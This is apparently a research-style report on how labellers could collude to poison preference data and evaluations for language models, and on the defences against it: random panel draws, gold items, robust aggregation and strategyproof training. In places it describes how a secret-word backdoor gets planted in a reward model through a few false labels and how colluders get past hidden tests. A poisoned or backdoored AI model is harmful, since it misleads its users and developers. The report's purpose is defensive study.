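| Defence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Drawing evaluators at random | Conferences have used it and measured its cost |
| Having different people write prompts and rate answers | Some AI projects do this, but its effect on collusion is unknown |
| Stopping pairs from checking each other's work | Conferences have used it |
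| Mixing labelling companies and regions | Conferences have used regional rules |
| Checking identities | Labelling companies do this, and some people get around it |
| Hiding evaluators' names from one another | Conferences and a debate experiment have used it |
| Recording each evaluator's chance of getting an item | Researchers have used such records to study conference reviews |
| Hidden items with known answers | AI data projects use them |
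| Combining or filtering labels to tolerate dishonesty | Mathematical proofs, and tests on AI preference data with simulated attacks |
| Removing the incentive to misreport | Mathematical proofs |
| Scoring labellers in a way that allows for chatbot use | Tests on AI preference data with simulated cheats |

### Random draws and small pools

To assign items at random, a developer needs a list of qualified people and software that gives them items rather than letting them choose. The software also has to limit skipping, because a labeller who can decline items until the one they want comes up has almost as much choice as one who picks from a list, as the leaderboard attacks showed. Labellers still need to be able to refuse distressing material, so the developer could let them rule out whole categories in advance and replace each skipped item with one drawn at random.

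The protection depends on how many people are qualified. Suppose three evaluators judge each item and four people in the pool coordinate. A pool of 12 allows 220 panels of three. Exactly two of the four sit on 48 of these panels, and three sit on another four, so the group has a majority on 52 of the 220, or 23.6%. In a pool of 40, it has a majority on 2.2% of panels.

| Qualified people | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 7 | Panel of 9 |
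|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23.6% | 15.2% | 7.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.8% | 3.2% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 40 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0% |

For a few decisive judgments in a small field, such as whether a model gives dangerous biological advice, a developer could ask nine of the 12 experts, so that a colluding group of four can't form a majority. This costs three times as much as a panel of three, so it would be too expensive for thousands of routine comparisons, and it can fail if a fifth expert joins the group.

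Small fields also need protection that doesn't depend on random assignment. People from neighbouring fields can check an expert's reasoning and sources, which leaves only the most specialised questions to the small pool of experts. Experts can declare their employers, shareholdings and publications, much as reviewers declare conflicts of interest.

In peer review, random assignment sometimes means that the person who knows most about a paper doesn't review it. The same loss of expertise should be small for everyday chatbot questions. For specialised questions, the developer has to choose between a small pool of evaluators that is easier for colluders to capture and a larger one that includes people who know less.

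### Separating writers, raters and checkers

Having one person write the prompt and another rate the answers would hinder the secret-word attack if the software chooses the rater at random. Otherwise, the writer could send the prompt to a friend.

The drawback is that a rater who did not ask the question may not know what the writer would have found useful. To keep the writer's judgment, a developer could let writers rate their own conversations, as Bai and colleagues did, and have strangers re-rate a random sample. The developer could then look more closely at writers whose ratings often differ from the strangers'.

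A ban on two people checking each other's work helps only where some people produce items that others check, such as test questions. The software needs a record of who has checked whom, including in earlier projects, because two people could otherwise take turns checking each other's work. In a large pool, the rule hardly limits the choice of checkers.

A group of seven, like the one that wrote and validated the AgentCollabBench tasks, has 21 pairs. If the rule lets only one person in each pair check the other's work, each person can check three colleagues and be checked by the other three. This leaves few options for assigning checkers, and rings of three or more people are still possible. To rule out every ring, the group would need a strict order in which people check only those below them, and then nobody would check the person at the top.

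### Mixing companies, regions and cohorts

Labellers who know one another often work for the same company or live in the same area. Suppose the pool of 12 has four people from each of three companies, and each panel has one person from each company. If all four colluders work for the same company, they never have a majority, although every panel includes one of them. If two work for one company and one works for each of the others, they have a majority on 25% of the items, slightly more than the 23.6% under a simple random draw.

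The rule therefore works against groups that form in one workplace, but not against people who meet online. A developer can extend it by keeping people who joined in the same week off the same panel, which would hinder an organiser who opens many accounts at once.

Mixing also helps with honest mistakes that colleagues share, because drawing on several companies gives the developer more independent opinions. But it can't remove a bias that affects all the companies. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 20% of the labels come from people whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. This shifts the overall preference by 3 points, however those people are distributed.

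Each additional company needs its own contract, training and supervision. Companies may also apply the same rating scale differently, as NVIDIA's two suppliers seem to have done, so the developer has to adjust for that before comparing their labels.

### Checking accounts and hiding names

Random assignment doesn't stop one person from using several accounts, because it selects accounts rather than people. Checking identity documents at sign-up isn't enough, because people who trade accounts let someone else do the work after passing the check. The labelling company would also need to look for accounts that share a device or bank details, and confirm from time to time that the owner is working. It could do this with a short video call, perhaps, though the owner could still take the call and then hand the work to someone else.

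Such checks collect sensitive data from people who are often badly paid, and a mistake can cost an honest labeller their income. A developer could reserve the strictest checks for work where manipulation would do the most harm.

Hiding evaluators' names makes it harder for strangers to form a pact and for an outsider to find the right person to bribe. It does little against people who already know one another or have agreed on a simple rule beforehand.

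Isolation also disadvantages workers, since contact with colleagues can help them get better pay, as it did in Bai and colleagues' project. A developer can keep most of the protection by hiding who else is rating an item while still letting workers discuss their working conditions.

### Recording the draw

If the developer records each evaluator's chance of being assigned each item, it can later estimate what a different assignment would have produced, as Saveski and colleagues did with conference reviews. The record doesn't prevent collusion, but the developer could use it to estimate, for example, how the preferences would have looked if one company had supplied half as many labels.

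The record also makes suspicions easier to test. Suppose a group of labellers prefers answers recommending one medicine 90% of the time, and everyone else prefers them 50% of the time. If the software drew all the items at random and both groups judged many of them, differences in the questions they saw are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap would be much harder to interpret if people had chosen their own tasks.

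These records are easy to keep, apart from the need to protect workers' privacy. But according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the RLHF data open to outside analysis sometimes doesn't even identify the raters.

### Hidden tests and repeated items

Many projects mix in items with known answers to catch careless labellers. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) points out that this makes little sense for tasks with several equally good answers, such as translating a paragraph. Many comparisons between chatbot answers have the same problem.

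At least some tests should cover subjects that an outsider might target, since colluders can answer honestly on everything else. Colluders can also identify tests by comparing notes. If each ordinary comparison goes to one labeller and each test goes to many, an item that two colluders have both seen must be a test. The developer can prevent this by using each test once or by also giving ordinary items to several labellers.

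Showing labellers the same item twice checks whether their opinions are stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such repeats in two existing datasets. In one, a person's two ratings of nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in a fifth of 683 pairs. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In the other dataset, 17% of 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points although the two prompts meant the same thing.

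Showing a labeller the same item more than once can expose guesswork, but it is a poor test for collusion. A labeller who has agreed to favour one product can do so every time, and will then look more reliable than an honest colleague.

### Tolerating a dishonest majority

Majority voting fails once dishonest people outnumber honest ones. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that a manager can still find good items by personally rating a small number of items.

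The method assumes that honest evaluators roughly agree about which items are best. If half of the evaluators are honest, they form one large group with similar opinions, and at most two separate groups of that size can exist. The manager trusts whichever group better matches the manager's own ratings. In practice, two evaluators may not have rated any of the same items, so the software has to find the groups from patterns in the whole table of ratings.

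The manager's own ratings are essential when honest people are in the minority. A dishonest group could copy the honest group's pattern of high and low ratings but attach it to different items. Both groups would then be equally consistent, and the manager could not tell from their ratings alone which one to believe.

The guarantee uses three quantities:

- α is the share of evaluators who are reliable.
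- β is the share of items that the manager wants to select, such as the best tenth.
- ε is the loss in average quality that the manager will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a project with equal numbers of evaluators and items, if each evaluator rates at least a constant times 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the manager rates at least a constant times log(1/(αβε))/(βε²), then with a probability of at least 99%, the average quality of the selected items is at most ε below that of the best possible selection. Neither minimum grows with the size of the project. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest evaluators are a majority, coordinate perfectly and know exactly how the honest ones behave.

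The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The software assigns items at random.
- Reliable evaluators make independent errors.
- If the manager considers one item much better than another, reliable evaluators do too on average, though some may be harsher than others.

If half the evaluators are reliable, the target is the best tenth and the acceptable loss is 0.1, the first expression equals 800,000 ratings per evaluator, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. Halving the reliable share would make this number eight times larger. Steinhardt and colleagues think fewer ratings would probably be enough, but their theorem is more useful as evidence that such a defence can exist than for deciding how many ratings to collect.

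The method also gives the manager's opinion special status. This suits projects in which labellers stand in for the model's designers, but not projects meant to gather the public's opinion, because the method would treat an honest group that disagrees with the manager as unreliable.

### Making training less sensitive to false labels

Reward models tolerate random labelling errors fairly well without any defence. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random and measured the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Halving that gap required swapping 16% of the labels in one model and 33% in another. By contrast, Rando and Tramèr needed only 0.5% to make a reward model usually prefer the harmful answer when the secret word was present. A developer who tests a system with random errors could therefore greatly overestimate its resistance to coordinated ones.

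*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes a defence for DPO that calculates how much flipping each comparison's label would affect training. It then removes the comparisons where the effect would be largest, or gives them less weight. It doesn't identify which labels are false.

The researchers tested this by flipping 30% of the labels in 160,000 public comparisons and measuring how far each model was from one trained on the original labels. When the flips hit the most influential comparisons, the defence reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack designed to produce a chosen model, the best version of the defence was only 9% better than a simple penalty for moving away from the starting model.

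In further tests on three datasets, two versions of the defence helped when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack because it lost honest information. Most of the successful attacks altered only 1% to 5% of the labels, so this defence seems least useful at the levels of manipulation a small group could achieve. The main tests also used much simpler models than commercial chatbots.

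### Removing the reward for misreporting

Labellers may misreport their preferences even without a bribe or a pact, because they care how the model behaves. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by misreporting.

They show why some existing methods fail this test. In a version of their example, a model can give answer A or B, and the developer chooses the one with the higher total value to two labellers. The first labeller cares only about detail and the second only about warmth.

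| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 |

If both labellers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer chooses A. Now suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. A then appears worth nothing to them, which lowers its total to 0.5, and the developer chooses B. The first labeller's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second labeller's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, one labeller who misreports like this can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

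Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating how much each labeller values each feature, then taking the median. Suppose three labellers value warmth at −1, 1 and 2. If the first labeller reports −100 instead, the median stays at 1, but the average drops from 0.67 to about −32. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

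This makes the method approximately strategyproof. Apart from a small logarithmic term, the most that a labeller can gain by misreporting is proportional to

κ√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the ways the model could behave. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit.

The median doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If two labellers slightly dislike warmth and a third badly needs it, the result still follows the preference of the two. With more labellers, the median tends to get closer to the average, but estimation errors become a bigger problem. Part of the possible loss is proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers, so keeping that part constant with twice as many labellers requires four times as many comparisons from each. NVIDIA's labellers supplied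 only about 20 to 30 labels each, far too few to estimate one person's views on thousands of features.

The guarantee also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature separately, for instance by making answers more detailed without making them colder. Without an assumption of this kind, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total with k labellers, or a tenth with ten. The proof uses a classic result about voting. With three or more possible outcomes, a voting rule that always picks a definite winner can be strategyproof only if it follows one fixed voter or if at most two of the outcomes can ever win. Following one voter out of ten may give the other nine the outcome they like least.

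Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's choices without estimating each person's values. Under their assumptions, RLHF benefits or harms each person as much, on average, as a model that answers each question by drawing a labeller at random and following that person's choice. If labellers always pick the answer they prefer, even when the difference is slight, nobody can gain by lying. The first labeller in the example gained by exaggerating, which is impossible when labellers only choose between two answers. Real labellers are less consistent, so the result holds only approximately.

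Following a random labeller can, in theory, lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a few people have a strong need and most people mildly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited on four sets of real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers. Some of those people would still have been better off with a model that chose at random.

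None of these guarantees replaces a sound assignment of items to labellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues fix each labeller's items in advance, and Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that who labels what is already settled. A labeller who can choose tasks can gain influence without lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore argues that platforms must design their sampling, as well as their incentives and the way they combine answers, to withstand manipulation.

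The guarantees also cover only labellers who act alone and care about the finished model. A bribed labeller will misreport even if they gain nothing from the model, and a colluding majority can set the median.

### Why rewarding agreement can backfire

Companies can reward labellers for agreeing with one another, but labellers who coordinate can then earn the highest scores. A common improvement rewards agreement on the same question and subtracts agreement across different questions. If 95% of messages are harmless, two people who answer "harmless" every time always agree, but they agree just as often across different messages, so they earn nothing.

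This improvement fails when labellers copy from a chatbot, because the chatbot's answers change from question to question and two labellers who copy the same chatbot will usually match. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the developer put the same questions to a chatbot. The software groups the questions by the chatbot's answer and applies the agreement score within each group, so labellers earn points only for agreement that the chatbot's answers don't explain.

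Take a group of comparisons in which the chatbot always preferred the first answer. Suppose that the first answer is really better in half of them and longer in half, that length is unrelated to quality, and that an honest labeller picks the better answer 80% of the time.

| Pair of labellers | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
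| Both copy the chatbot | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The third pair shows that labellers who agree on a rule in advance can still outscore honest ones, as long as the rule has nothing to do with the chatbot. But they benefit only when the software compares them with each other, and it picks who is compared with whom at random. If colluders make up a share c of the labellers, a colluder's average score is 0.5c and an honest labeller's is 0.18(1 − c), so colluders score higher once c exceeds about 26%.

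Random assignment would usually keep a small group well below that share. But if people can choose their tasks, the group could exceed it on one subject, as the four labellers did when they supplied 40% of the labels on the medicine.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each rated by four people. They replaced some of the labellers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. Their method ranked a randomly chosen honest labeller above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% for simple agreement and 70% for the improved version. In the least favourable tenth of the simulated crowds, all the older methods did worse than chance, while the new method stayed at about 77% or slightly below.

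The advantage was much smaller on three tasks that involved judging offensive comments. The method works best if the developer asks the same chatbot the cheats use. If the developer doesn't know which chatbot that is, Zhang and colleagues suggest trying several and taking each labeller's lowest score. Some of the original labellers scored below the average cheat, so a low score alone would be a poor reason to dismiss anyone.

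*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a method that updates the weight of each worker's feedback over time, aiming to give truthful workers more influence or pay in the long run.

### Honest people who look like colluders

People who share a culture, a profession or a political outlook may agree with one another and disagree with everyone else, as colluding evaluators might. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting on labels can under-represent social groups. If only 10% of labellers recognise an insult, a filter that removes people who disagree with the majority will remove the ones who understood it.

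Filtering out inconsistent labellers can also shift the ratings. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A developer who applied this filter would end up with a stricter model, perhaps without intending to. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether the filter would improve the model. They also found that labellers' demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it in advance.

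Shared working conditions could produce similar patterns. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that labellers under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. This is a hypothesis, and most public evidence of such stress comes from content moderators. But it leads to useful checks, such as whether preferences drift during a session or shift when the instructions change. Either would point towards working conditions. The effect of a pact to promote a product would more likely be constant and limited to one subject.

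Another check is to recruit new evaluators with the same background but no contact with the suspected group. If a dozen cardiologists prefer one treatment because of their training, other cardiologists should tend to prefer it too. If the new recruits don't share the preference, a pact becomes more plausible, though the first group may instead have trained at the same hospital.

Most flags will probably fall on honest people, as in peer review, so a developer should use flags first to protect the items being evaluated. It can send disputed comparisons to a new random panel and keep the original labels, so that minority opinions stay on record. It can also pay for careful work whether or not the labeller agrees with others, and let anyone it suspects explain their choices. Random draws and the separation of roles limit colluders without requiring the developer to decide who is colluding.
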